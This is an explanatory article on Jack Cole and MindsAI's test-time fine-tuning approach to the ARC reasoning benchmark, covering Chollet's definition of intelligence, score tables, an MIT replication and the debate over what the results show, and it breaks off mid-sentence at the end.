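# Jack Cole on abstraction, test-time fine-tuning and what ARC shows about language models

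## ARC, Chollet's definition of intelligence, and Cole's first entries, 2019 to 2023

Jack Cole is a clinical psychologist and software developer who led MindsAI, a small team that set record scores on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC and the definition of intelligence behind it in 2019, while working at Google. For the next four years, neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, did badly on the test. Cole attributes much of this to how people used them. He argues that a language model handles a new kind of task poorly while its weights (the numbers learned in training) stay fixed, and that much of the missing ability appears once the model trains briefly on each task before answering. Cole developed this approach with Mohamed Osman, a MindsAI colleague, and their joint paper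 is the fullest account of it.

### The puzzles

In an ARC task, the solver is usually shown about three demonstration pairs, each consisting of an input grid and an output grid. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The same unstated rule turns input into output in every pair. The solver then receives a new input grid, occasionally two or three, and must construct the matching output for each, choosing its height and width as well as the colour of every cell. An output is marked wrong if even one cell is incorrect.

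Cole and Osman (2025) give an easy example of an ARC task in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*. The input grids contain isolated coloured cells. In the outputs, every red cell gains four yellow cells at its corners and every blue cell gains four orange cells along its sides, while cyan and magenta cells don't change. The solver has to work out from three example pairs which colour calls for which pattern, then draw the right patterns on the test grid. Chollet (2019) reproduces other tasks in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, including some that involve completing a symmetrical design, cleaning noise off a picture, or extending a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle.

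The ARC tasks assume only core knowledge, a term from developmental psychology for basic notions that humans seem to have at birth or acquire very early. They don't require language or facts about the world. Chollet lists four groups of core knowledge: objects that hold together and persist, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and simple arithmetic, and elementary geometry such as symmetry, rotation and containment. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, he described it as what any four- or five-year-old knows. He was more guarded in the 2019 paper, where he acknowledged that psychologists have not settled what people know innately and that ARC may not capture it properly.

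ARC has 1,000 tasks. The original rules put 400 in a training set and 600 in an evaluation set, kept 200 of the latter private, and allowed three attempts at each test grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, describe the arrangement that later replaced this one, with two attempts and four sets:

- 400 public training tasks, which are the easiest and introduce the core knowledge that the rest rely on;
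- 400 harder public evaluation tasks, on which researchers can check their own systems;
- 100 semi-private tasks for testing commercial models over the internet, at some risk that the tasks leak to the companies;
- 100 private tasks, the private test set, which the organisers have never released and which decide the official records.

The private test set matters because a developer who has seen a puzzle can write its solution into a program. People find the tasks fairly easy, and two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. In a New York University study, ten online workers attempted each public evaluation task, and 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the ten. That figure shows that the puzzles are solvable, but it is not a typical worker's score.

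### Skill and intelligence

Chollet begins his case for such a test by criticizing how AI researchers measured progress. They built systems that played chess or video games well and took the skill as a sign of intelligence. That inference is reasonable for humans, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have learned it with abilities that are useful for other things too. It fails for machines because programmers can "buy" as much skill as they like by writing their own knowledge of the game into the system or giving it practically unlimited practice. Chollet calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns what it starts with and what it then experiences into skill at tasks that neither it nor its makers prepared for.

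The paper also states this as a formula. In simplified form, a task adds to a system's intelligence the quantity

(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this ratio over the courses that training might take, counting as zero any in which the system never reaches the required skill. He then weights the result by how much people value the task and averages over a chosen range of tasks. Skill is the average score that the system's final program gets on the task. The other three terms rest on algorithmic complexity, written H, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. H(solution) is the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough, and H(solution | X) is the length still needed when X is already available.

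Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts on the task:

priors = [H(solution) − H(solution | initial system)] ÷ H(solution)

Chollet defines experience as the relevant, new information that a system gets from training on the task. At each step, it equals the drop in H(solution | system) when the new data arrives. He adds up these drops and divides by H(solution). Repetition adds nothing to a fast learner's total, because data it has already absorbed no longer counts as new. Irrelevant knowledge adds very little, so if a system has read widely, only the parts of its reading that bear on the puzzle count much.

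Generalization difficulty is what remains of the solution after one takes into account both the initial system and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly:

generalization difficulty = H(solution | simplest training solution, initial system) ÷ H(solution)

Chollet illustrates the gap with points on a line. Suppose the point −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it mislabels a new point, −0.1, which is also true. A program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one is longer, but it labels the new point correctly. If the shortest rule that fits the known examples also works on all the new ones, the task has zero generalization difficulty and a system gets no credit for solving it.

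Suppose the shortest solution to a puzzle is 100 bits long. One system starts with 40 of those bits, gets another 20 from the demonstration pairs, and has to generalize to find the last 40. Leaving skill aside, its ratio is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67. A second system starts with 70 bits, gets the same 20 from the pairs, and has only 10 left to find, so its ratio is 0.1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.11. Both systems solve the puzzle, but the first system's ratio is six times as high. Prior knowledge lowers the ratio both by increasing the divisor and by reducing the difficulty.

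Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because no general procedure computes H. Chollet offers it as a guide for building approximations and better tests, and does not claim to have found the one true definition. An ARC score is even cruder, because it is only the percentage of tasks solved and does not account for the knowledge or practice that went into solving them. Chollet tried to limit both by using few demonstration pairs and handmade tasks that developers cannot see in advance, but he admitted that ARC did not measure how much generalization its tasks require. Nor had anyone shown that success on ARC predicts success at anything else. Later critics have questioned both the definition and the test. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) endorses skill-acquisition efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment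 before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark so closely tied to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class.

Chollet's formal scheme separates the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, a distinction that bears directly on Cole's later work. A neural network together with its training algorithm is an intelligent system, and the trained network, running without further learning, is a skill program. The formalism scores only the skill program, but Chollet calls this a bookkeeping device and adds that in real life the entire learning system takes part in the evaluation and keeps adapting.

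### What solvers could do by 2023

In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach ARC, including deep learning, which trains large, many-layered neural networks on data. Chollet instead recommended program synthesis, which searches for an explicit program that reproduces a task's demonstration pairs and then runs it on the test grid. A researcher would first write a small programming language whose basic commands expressed core knowledge, and the search would combine those commands into candidate programs. By 2020 Chollet was also proposing that neural networks could guide the search, so Chollet's pessimism was about networks working alone.

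The first public contest, held on the competition site Kaggle in 2020, went as this advice suggested. Johan Sokrates Wind, under the username Icecuber, won with a brute-force program. It applied simple functions to pieces of the input grids, then kept applying more functions to the results until some chain of transformations produced the demonstration outputs. It solved about 20% of the private test set, while no deep-learning entry passed 1%.

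Brute-force search is limited because the number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length. Even so, Chollet and colleagues report that all the 2020 entries pooled together could solve 49% of the private tasks, although the test was built to resist shortcuts. These entries were simple search programs that learned nothing from one task to the next. Chollet had warned of unintelligent shortcuts in 2019, and the pooled result is a reason to be cautious about treating any ARC score, including Cole's, as a direct measure of intelligence.

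Language models arrived in the meantime but made little difference to ARC results at first. They can attempt ARC if someone writes the grids out as rows of numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of the public evaluation tasks when given a plain prompt in this format. Cole and Osman collect several later attempts. One group gave whole tasks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and solved 10.6% of the public tasks combined. Another described the grids to GPT-4 as lists of objects and solved 23 of the 50 easiest tasks.

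All these experiments used frozen models, whose weights do not change while they are in use. A frozen model can still pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning, and the scores above zero suggest that some of this was happening. Cole and Osman also read the results this way, saying that frozen models recognise some patterns but struggle with the abstraction that ARC demands. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024) wrote in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* that neural networks had not yet managed to generalize far beyond their training data, and in June 2024 Chollet was still telling interviewers that program search worked better on ARC than language models did. The low scores could mean that neural networks lacked the ability ARC tests for, or that they had it only while their weights were changing, which none of these experiments allowed.

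### Cole and the 2023 ARCathon

Cole came to ARC from outside the large AI laboratories. In an introduction on the forum of Numenta, a company that studies the brain to build AI, Jack_Cole describes having a private practice in clinical psychology and an app-development and consulting business. Jack_Cole also mentions an interest in both the human mind and artificial intelligence: "I think both can inform us about the other." Cole's profile on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, lists language models, fine-tuning and artificial general intelligence as interests.

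Cole's first successes came in the ARCathon. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the ARC contests, Chollet held this competition in 2022 and 2023 with Lab42, a non-profit AI laboratory in Davos. Cole and Osman entered a language model that wrote the output grid directly, without first generating a program. They also trained it further on each puzzle's own demonstration pairs before it answered, a step they call test-time fine-tuning. They say an early version of this system took first place in 2023. Chollet and colleagues report that the team scored 33% on the private test set at the end of that contest, and credit the pair with pioneering both direct answering and training at test time on ARC.

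*Awesome ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus)*, a list of resources that enthusiasts keep, credits Cole with solving 34 of the 100 hidden tasks by early 2024. It credits two other entrants, Mehran Kazeminia and Michael Hodel, with 31 each for ensembles, which pool the answers of several solvers. Hodel later joined MindsAI. A gap of three tasks in a hundred is weak evidence that Cole's method was better. It was more surprising that a neural network had matched the ensembles at all, three years after the best deep-learning entry had failed to pass 1%. Chollet and colleagues credit Cole and Osman for their 2023 result, but elsewhere in the same report they write that every top approach before 2024 relied on program search, and the two claims are hard to reconcile.

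In their joint paper of 2025, the pair explain, in hindsight, why they chose neural networks when almost everyone else had given up on them. They regard ARC puzzles as closer to perception than to calculation. In their view, even a few basic concepts combine into a nearly endless supply of possible transformations, so searching through them is unlikely to work, whereas deep learning has its best record on perceptual problems such as vision and language. They argue that the right abstractions for such problems come from an untrained network working together with the algorithm that adjusts its weights, and that an ARC solver should keep both. Their case for deep learning is stronger than their case against search, because search had held the ARC record for three years and the pooled programs of 2020 scored higher than the MindsAI entry of 2023.

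Early information about the method spread mostly through informal channels. In late 2023 Lab42 published a post by Cole and Osman titled "Dataset-Induced Meta-Learning (and other tricks)". Meta-learning means training a system to learn new tasks quickly. An interview with Cole as the ARC record holder followed in early 2024. In *Solution Summary*, the rival contestant ironbar recalls having little more than interviews to work from and using educated guesses to reproduce MindsAI's results. The only clear point in the interviews was that the team considered test-time fine-tuning its biggest contribution.

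## How Cole's system trains on each puzzle before answering, 2023 to 2024

Rivals had been guessing at the details of Cole's system until he and Osman published them in a 2025 paper. Before the contest, they train an existing language model on code and ARC-like puzzles. For each contest puzzle, the system turns the demonstration pairs into practice puzzles and trains on them briefly. It then answers several rotated and flipped copies of the puzzle and submits the most common answers.

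### Reading a puzzle as text

The language model in the paper is LongT5, a version of Google's T5 that accepts long inputs. Chollet and colleagues describe MindsAI's model as a T5 from Salesforce, so the team may have used more than one. The system writes each grid row by row, using one digit for each cell's colour and a space between rows. If 1 means blue and 2 means red, two blue cells above two red ones become "11 22". Labels such as "train", "test", "input" and "output" separate the grids, and the word "solve" prompts the model to produce the missing grid.

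LongT5 has an encoder, which processes the whole puzzle, and a decoder, which writes the answer one token (a small unit of text) at a time. In the encoder, each token can draw on the tokens both before and after it. Most chatbots run on decoder-only models, in which a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model processes an input grid without any information from the output grid that follows. Cole and Osman tried decoder-only models of similar size and got substantially worse results. They think LongT5 did better mainly because its encoder uses context in both directions, but they could not run the experiments that would separate this effect from those of other differences between the designs.

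The two also wanted the model to process all the demonstration pairs together. They describe a puzzle that mirrors red objects horizontally and blue objects vertically, with both colours in the test grid. An older method, Proto-Net, would turn each demonstration pair into a list of numbers and average the lists, which could destroy the link between colour and direction.

The decoder writes the output grid directly instead of writing a program to produce it. A program has the advantage that anyone can check it by running it on the demonstration pairs. But it has to spell out the rule completely and work on every possible input, which the pair consider harder than drawing one grid. Their own early trials with programs did worse.

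### Training before the contest

Cole and Osman found that training on computer code improved ARC scores more than training on ordinary language tasks did. They suggest this is because code demands closer attention to context. Continuing a program from the middle requires tracking its variables, whereas a reader can often guess how a sentence in the middle of a paragraph will end.

Programs called generators produced most of the ARC-like puzzles. Some generators string together commands from a small programming language, partly inspired by the one in Icecuber's winning search program of 2020. The model learned to predict both the command names and the output grid, and it did better than when it learned to predict only one of them. Other generators damage a symmetrical picture for the model to repair, set counting problems, or apply simple rules that change each cell according to its neighbours.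 In early 2024 the team added RE-ARC, Michael Hodel's generators for new examples of all 400 public training tasks, and scores improved again.

The generators deliberately include more clues than a puzzle needs. If the examples leave the rule ambiguous, the model may store one reading in its weights and apply it to later puzzles without checking.

Chollet objects that synthetic training puzzles are a way of anticipating the test, but the pair deny that the training merely gives the model solutions to memorize. They say it teaches core knowledge and some habits that people apply to puzzles without noticing, such as preferring simple rules and checking a guess against every example. The model even has to learn that each example consists of an input and an output. Without this training, they argue, it would use much of its processing to work out what kind of problem it has been given.

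### Training on the puzzle's own examples

A contest puzzle gives the answers for its demonstration pairs but not for its test grid, so test-time fine-tuning (TTFT) holds out one of those pairs and treats it as the test.

Suppose a puzzle has three demonstration pairs, A, B and C. The system can hide C's output, present A and B as examples, and ask the model to produce the hidden grid. It can also hide A's or B's output, which makes three practice puzzles. The two remaining pairs can appear in either order, which doubles the number to six. Each of the six can appear in eight orientations (four rotations and their mirror images), for a total of 3 × 2 × 8 = 48 practice puzzles.

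The system also shuffles the ten colours at random, which can be done in 3,628,800 ways. Every grid in a practice puzzle gets the same rotation and the same new colours, so the puzzle's rule stays consistent. All of the variants come from the same three examples.

For each practice puzzle, the training measures how much probability the model gives to the correct hidden grid:

loss = −log P(correct output | the other grids, current weights)

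The loss is zero if the model gives the right grid a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. An algorithm called an optimizer then changes the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. After a brief round of these updates, the model attempts the real test grid. Cole and Osman let the optimizer change every weight for simplicity and reliability, though they accept that less computationally demanding methods, which train only a small set of added weights, might also work.

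TTFT follows from the pair's view that new abstractions come from a network and its optimizer working together. If a developer freezes the network before the test, the optimizer can no longer help with a new puzzle. In Chollet's terms, TTFT uses the whole intelligent system during the test, not just a finished skill program.

Cole and Osman illustrate the idea with a puzzle whose answer is the colour of the line that does not intersect the others. In the first few examples, that line may also be the thinnest, so a solver could settle on "choose the thinnest line". They call this a wrong framing. It is hard to escape because the solver has by then processed the grids with thickness in mind and may have discarded what it needed to know about crossings. It has to reread the grids from the beginning with a better idea of what matters, which Cole and Osman call reframing. TTFT makes this possible.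 If the thinnest line in the held-out pair crosses another, the model gets the pair wrong, and the optimizer shifts the weights away from the thickness rule before the next reading. But if the thinnest line gives the right colour in every example, training on the examples can only strengthen the mistake.

TTFT may also raise scores by reducing small errors. A model can find the right rule but fail the whole puzzle by colouring a cell or two wrongly, and the pair expect practice on the same rule to make this less common. Their results don't separate the two effects, so a higher score after TTFT doesn't by itself show that the model has formed a new abstraction.

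### Choosing an answer

The decoder generates one token at a time, so a single bad choice early in the sequence can ruin a grid. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial answers and comparing their total probabilities. Suppose the model gives one colour a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, but the best continuation has a probability of 0.5 after the first colour and 0.9 after the second. Always taking the most likely next token produces a sequence with probability 0.30. Beam search also keeps the second path, so it finds the more probable sequence, at 0.36.

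The last step is AIRV, which stands for Augment, Inference, Reverse-augmentation and Vote. The system rotates or flips the whole puzzle, solves the transformed copy, and returns the answer to the original orientation. It repeats this for several orientations and picks the grid that appears most often. Cole and Osman explain that voting works because a puzzle has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so mistakes tend to scatter. If three of eight copies produce the same grid and the other five each produce a different one, the grid with three votes wins. The model has to be fairly good already, because if it applies the same wrong rule to every copy, a wrong answer will win the vote.

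### How much each step added

Cole and Osman measured these steps on the private test set, with two hours on a single P100, an older graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. For 100 puzzles, that allowed an average of 72 seconds each for training and answering. They tested three sizes of LongT5 but fully trained only the middle one, called base. They trained the small and large models on about a tenth of the data because they lacked computing power.

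| LongT5 model | Training data | No aids | AIRV with beam search | TTFT and AIRV with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | about 10% | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Base | full | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Large | about 10% | 10% | 18% | 26% |

The paper describes the base model's gains as 260% from AIRV and a further 300% from TTFT. These are ratios (13 is 2.6 times 5, and 39 is three times 13), and the actual increases are 160% and 200%. The AIRV step also includes beam search, so the first gain cannot be attributed to voting alone. The pair did not report TTFT without AIRV, so these figures don't show how well the trained model would do with a single attempt at each answer.

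The rise from 13% to 39% is still large, equal to 26 more puzzles out of 100, on tasks that neither the team nor the model had seen. However, the 5% model had already gone through all the ARC-style training, so the experiment shows what TTFT adds to a model prepared for this kind of puzzle rather than to an ordinary language model.

In December 2024, the organisers, Chollet and colleagues, wrote that they knew of no direct-answering system that scored above 11% without training at test time. However, the large model reached 18% with frozen weights once it had beam search and voting. This was still less than half of what the base model achieved with TTFT.

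The effect of size is harder to judge because the base model differs from the others in both size and training. Cole and Osman conclude that a larger model does better without TTFT, while more ARC training makes TTFT more effective. Their table gives some support for the second claim, since TTFT added 7 percentage points to the small model and 8 to the large one, but 26 to the mid-sized base model. Size alone is unlikely to produce that pattern. Separating the two effects would require a base model trained on a tenth of the data or a large model trained on all of it, and they report neither. They also acknowledge that large models take longer to fine-tune, which matters under a two-hour limit.

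Their proposed explanation is that long training moves basic ARC concepts into the network's early layers, leaving the later layers more room to learn what is specific to a new puzzle. They base this hypothesis on other researchers' studies of how features develop in networks, and did not examine the layers of their own models.

### The 2024 records and the missed prize

MindsAI held the private-set record at about 34% when the ARC Prize contest began in June 2024. That month, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt scored 51% on public evaluation tasks using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Reports spread that he had beaten the record, but Melanie Mitchell explains in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that the two figures were not comparable because they came from different sets of tasks. In July, ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3* announced that Cole, Osman and Hodel had reached 41%, the first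 private-set score above 40%. They finished the contest with 55.5%. Cole and Osman report a best score of 58% for a version with further optimizations and more ARC training.

MindsAI had the highest score but did not receive the first prize, because the rules required winners to publish their code and the team chose not to. The $25,000 prize went to the ARChitects, who had scored 53.5%. Nobody won the much larger grand prize, which required 85%. ARC Prize admitted that its incentives for publishing did not suit well-funded research startups and named MindsAI as an example. By March 2025, MindsAI had become part of Tufa Labs, a research laboratory in Zurich. Osman said that month in *Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), an interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, that $25,000 was not enough to justify sharing the full system. The team did publish its code in 2025, when ARC Prize (2025)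 awarded it third place in a contest on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

The final scores of MindsAI and the ARChitects differed by about two puzzles. ARC Prize warns that contestants had by then made roughly 10,000 submissions against the same 100 private tasks. Each score gives developers a little information about the hidden answers, so over time they can end up adjusting their systems to those puzzles.

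### An independent test at MIT

MindsAI had not published its code, so other researchers had to build their own versions. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) built one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) using Meta's Llama 3 models, and described it in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. Like MindsAI, they held out each demonstration pair in turn, transformed the resulting practice puzzles, and voted over several versions of the answer. But they left the model's original weights unchanged and trained a separate LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) for each puzzle, using at most 250 practice examples.

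They first tested the parts of the method on 80 public evaluation tasks, using a model with one billion weights. The full procedure solved 29 tasks, about six times as many as the same model solved without it. Removing the rotations, flips and other transformations reduced that total by 16. Training on input-output pairs without other pairs as context reduced it by 11. Using one adapter for all the puzzles reduced it by 7, which suggests that the model benefits from specializing in each puzzle and not just from more practice with ARC.

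On all 400 public evaluation tasks, their eight-billion-weight model rose from 18.3% to 47.1% with test-time training and voting. Applying the same procedure to another eight-billion-weight model, built by a team centred on Cornell University, gave 53.0%. That model had scored 39.3% with the Cornell team's own, simpler form of test-time training. When Akyürek and colleagues combined it with a system that writes programs, the score reached 61.9%, close to the human average of 60.2%. (Their results table prints 62.8% for the same combination.)

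The public tasks may have been in Llama's original training data, and the MIT group had used 80 of them to choose its settings. The combined system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private tasks. But leaked answers would probably also have raised the score before test-time training, so they don't easily explain a jump from 18.3% to 47.1%.

In the MIT tests, larger Llama models did better without test-time training, as in MindsAI's experiment, but the models with one billion and three billion weights scored the same once it was added. This comparison is cleaner than the one between the LongT5 models because the Llama models had received the same kind of ARC training. It supports the view that TTFT lets a small model catch up with a somewhat larger one.

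Akyürek and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write 6,426 puzzle generators, then found that the model did better after test-time training if they left the resulting puzzles out of its earlier training. This seems to conflict with Cole's emphasis on heavy training beforehand, but it is evidence against only one batch of synthetic puzzles and does not show that a model can do without such training. The model still trained on examples from Hodel's generators and on transformed versions of them, and it did worse without the geometric transformations. Llama solved none of the 80 test tasks before it had any ARC-style training.

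The quality of the puzzles may explain the difference. The MIT group show several model-written puzzles in which they could find no simple rule, and Cole and Osman tried to keep ambiguous examples out of their own data. But according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the joint MIT and Cornell entry did improve after training on 400,000 automatically generated puzzles from Cornell. Neither comparison separates quality from quantity, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess.

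Akyürek and colleagues also tried test-time training outside ARC, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly language-based reasoning tasks. They used Llama without any special preparation and gave it ten examples of each task. The frozen model scored 40.9% with no examples and 50.5% with the examples in its prompt. Training on the examples raised the score to 57.8%. In-context learning thus accounted for more of the improvement than changing the weights did, so training helped less than Cole's argument about frozen models would suggest. Matching brackets and ordering adjectives were among the tasks that improved most, but accuracy at evaluating true-or-false expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The researchers suspect that test-time training helps more with patterns than with step-by-step calculation, though they leave the question open.

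## What Chollet and Cole each concluded from the 2024 scores

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet about Cole's result in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, on the day the ARC Prize contest opened in June 2024. Cole's model had scored about 35% with 240 million weights, which Patel estimated was about a thousandth of the size of the leading models. People also vary in how well they do on such puzzles, and Patel asked whether language models now fell within that range. He also asked whether their ARC scores would soon rise sharply, as their scores on other tests had.

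### Chollet's reading of the result

Chollet agreed that Cole's approach was the best so far, but said the score depended on training the model beforehand on millions of generated ARC puzzles. He said a five-year-old who has never seen an IQ test brings only core knowledge to the puzzles and would still do much better.

The other was that TTFT is what makes the model work, because without it the score is "like 1-2%". Cole and Osman's own figures, published a year later, are less stark. The frozen base model scored 5%, beam search and voting raised that to 13%, and adding TTFT raised it to 39%. Chollet may have been thinking of an earlier version. He was also comparing a bare model with one that had both TTFT and what he called "a bunch of tricks", which gives a rise of at least seventeenfold. In Cole and Osman's figures, TTFT tripled the score of a model that already used beam search and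 voting.

Chollet calls this kind of learning "active inference". He means that a model learns from a task while working on it, not the neuroscience theory of perception and action that goes by the same name. He contrasts it with static inference, the usual practice of prompting a frozen model. Patel said that many believers in ever-larger models also want them to adapt in some way during use, and expect this to be fairly simple to add. Chollet replied that adaptation was the important part and would be hard to build. He later called 2024 the pivotal year in which research turned to test-time adaptation, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

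Chollet also told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases in which a model adapted on the spot to a task that was new relative to its training data. He said that if a language model scored 80% on ARC, the field would "quite possibly" be on track to artificial general intelligence, but only if nobody had trained the model on material meant to anticipate the test. By 2025 he was describing the first ARC more modestly. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, he calls it the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

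### What the practice puzzles count as

Cole, Osman and Hodel gave their view later that June on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. They adopted the term "active inference" for their method and predicted, correctly, that improvements could raise their score above 50%. They debated whether the method kept to the spirit of Chollet's definition of intelligence. They had some concerns, but agreed that it was promising and could be adapted to similar problems.

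Cole and Osman argue that the practice puzzles give the model priors, not memorized answers. Chollet accepts some training of this kind, since a language model has to learn core knowledge from somewhere. But he calls it cheating when developers generate so many puzzles that some are bound to overlap with the test.

In his formula, the practice puzzles count as experience if the starting point is the untrained network, and as priors if it is the model that enters the contest. Relevant practice lowers the ratio in both cases.

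Suppose again that a puzzle's shortest solution is 100 bits long. One system starts with 30 bits, gets 20 from the demonstration pairs and has to generalize to find the other 50, so its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2), or 1. A second system is identical but has another 40 bits from practice puzzles, so it has to find only 10 by generalizing. Its ratio is 0.1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.11. If the first system solves 20 such puzzles out of 100 and the second solves 40, the second has twice the score, but its average ratio over all 100 is only about 0.04, against 0.20 for the first. A system can therefore score higher on ARC than another and be less intelligent in Chollet's sense.

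The same accounting favours TTFT. The extra puzzles it creates during the test rearrange the demonstration pairs, which a frozen model also receives in its prompt, so they add almost no new information. TTFT also tripled the base model's score without any change to the earlier training. The formula excludes computing time, so this part of the improvement counts as greater efficiency, whatever one thinks of the practice puzzles.

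Chollet's two points also conflict somewhat. If the practice puzzles had given the model ready-made solutions, the frozen model should have been able to use them, yet it solved only 5% of the private tasks. That low score is the best evidence for Cole and Osman's claim that they were teaching priors.

Chollet could reply that the frozen model has the right pieces but fails to find them. He describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs, and TTFT as a way of assembling a few of them to fit the puzzle. On this account, fine-tuning could still draw on solutions the model had nearly memorized. Researchers could settle the matter by removing every practice puzzle that resembles a test puzzle, retraining the model, and measuring how much of the gain from TTFT remains.

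### Whether people bring as much

Cole and Osman's defence is stronger if people rely on similar priors. Patel argued that they do, and gave the example of a shape bouncing off a wall, which he recognised partly from playing games like Pong. He added that scores on Raven's matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns, have risen over the generations, perhaps because children now see more such patterns.

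Chollet classed bouncing as basic physics, and so as core knowledge. But he also said that people acquire most core knowledge through experience, in their first three or four years. This weakens his contrast between the child and the model, because his formula counts relevant experience against a learner whenever it was acquired, and a four-year-old has had a lot of practice with objects, movement and counting.

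The child's experience still differs in that nobody designed it with ARC in mind. Chollet also argued that core knowledge is too basic to require tens of millions of puzzles. Cole and Osman say that a model needs practice even with things people find obvious. That explains why they used so many puzzles, but a learner that needs so much practice to learn the basics is inefficient by Chollet's definition.

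Neither side measured how much relevant knowledge a child or the model brings to a puzzle. Chollet gave no data for his claim that a five-year-old could score over 50%. Greenblatt (2024) points out in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that Chollet's figure of about 85% for average adults comes from the easier training tasks. On the public evaluation tasks, the human average is closer to 60%.

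### Developers who know the test

In his 2019 paper, Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to a system from those that are new to both the system and its developers. He calls the ability to handle the latter developer-aware generalization, and the private test set is meant to measure it. He returned to the idea when discussing test-time training and overfitting (fitting a system too closely to known examples) in *Francois Chollet* (2025), an interview from the December 2024 NeurIPS conference.

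Nobody at MindsAI had seen the private tasks, but the team had 800 public ones to study. They wrote puzzle generators with ARC in mind. They also knew that rotating the grids or swapping the colours usually leaves an ARC rule intact, and TTFT relies on this to multiply its examples. The developers had therefore done some of the generalizing themselves before the contest began.

Scores from mid-2024 are consistent with this worry. One commenter on Greenblatt's post says the private-set record holder scored 34% on the private tasks and 52% on the public ones. Another reports 37% and 54%, with three attempts per puzzle. Overfitting to the public tasks would produce such a gap, but so would a harder private set, and Chollet says he made the private tasks last and that they are more varied.

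The same objection applies to program search. Chollet says the languages people write for ARC searches typically have 100 to 200 basic commands, and somebody who knows ARC has to choose them. Cole and Osman add that a person must also instruct the search to match inputs with outputs and to check a rule against the other pairs, whereas their model learns to do both in training. Chollet accepted that the test was partly at fault. He told Patel that some tasks were too similar to one another or to material online, and that he planned a new version.

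### Two ways to adapt

Cole and Chollet agree that a model with fixed weights can't adapt enough, but they disagree about the remedy. Test-time fine-tuning (TTFT) adapts the model by gradient descent, the usual method of training a network. Chollet says this is fast, because the error shows how to adjust the weights, but it needs many examples and generalizes only to cases close to them. Program search can learn a general rule from one or two examples but takes far more computation.

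Chollet places Cole's system and the search programs at opposite ends of one spectrum. Cole's model has millions of building blocks and combines them in shallow ways, while a search program combines a few blocks in deep and complicated ways. He expects the best solver to be somewhere in between, with neural networks guiding an explicit outer search. He thinks that without deeper search, test-time fine-tuning will be limited to puzzles fairly similar to those the model has trained on.

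Cole and Osman doubt that explicit search suits ARC, because they think the puzzles mainly test perception. They object, for example, to systems that begin by dividing every grid into objects, because what counts as an object may be ambiguous until one knows the rule. They also cite a finding that language models often overlook information in the middle of a long prompt, and do better when the question comes both before and after the material. They think this shows how much depends on reading with the right question in mind. Osman repeated the argument in his March 2025 interview, describing each puzzle as a new perceptual challenge.

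Their preference for having the model draw the output grid rather than write a program fits this view. They compare this to the choice between playing a game and writing out all its rules. They argue that a language model has to do much the same searching internally either way, so asking for code mostly adds difficulty.

Chollet told Patel that perception was not the obstacle. ARC grids are small and use only ten symbols, and a language model fine-tuned on some of the tasks can solve slight variations of them, so it can evidently read the grids. This does not answer Cole and Osman's broader claim, because a model may read every cell correctly and still attend to the wrong feature, as in their example of the solver that keeps choosing the thinnest line.

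Later work gives the perceptual view some support. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) treats the grids as images and builds in visual assumptions, such as that a shape stays the same shape when it moves or changes size. The network is trained from scratch on ARC data alone, then trained again on each new task at test time, and it performs strongly. In Chollet's terms, this design replaces some experience with priors.

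### Greenblatt's programs

In June 2024, Greenblatt tested the program-writing approach with a frozen model. He had GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle. He then showed the model what each of the 12 most promising programs got wrong and had it attempt about 3,000 repairs. The system ran every program on the demonstration pairs, kept those that reproduced all the outputs, and chose its answers by majority vote.

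This solved 50% of 100 randomly chosen public evaluation tasks, with a standard error of about five percentage points. An earlier version scored 51%, before he fixed a bug. The earlier program-writing attempts that Cole and Osman cite as signs of the method's limits did much worse. One of them, CodeIt, solved 14.8% of the evaluation tasks.

Without the repairs, the system reached 37%, and Greenblatt estimates that it would have needed about 100,000 programs per puzzle from the best prompt to reach 50%. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. Poor perception, in the literal sense of seeing the grids, also held GPT-4o back. Greenblatt found that it could not extract the colours from images larger than 12 by 12 cells and struggled even at 8 by 8, so he supplied text versions as well.

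The weights of GPT-4o never changed, which makes the result awkward for both Cole and Chollet. Greenblatt argues that one of three claims must be false:

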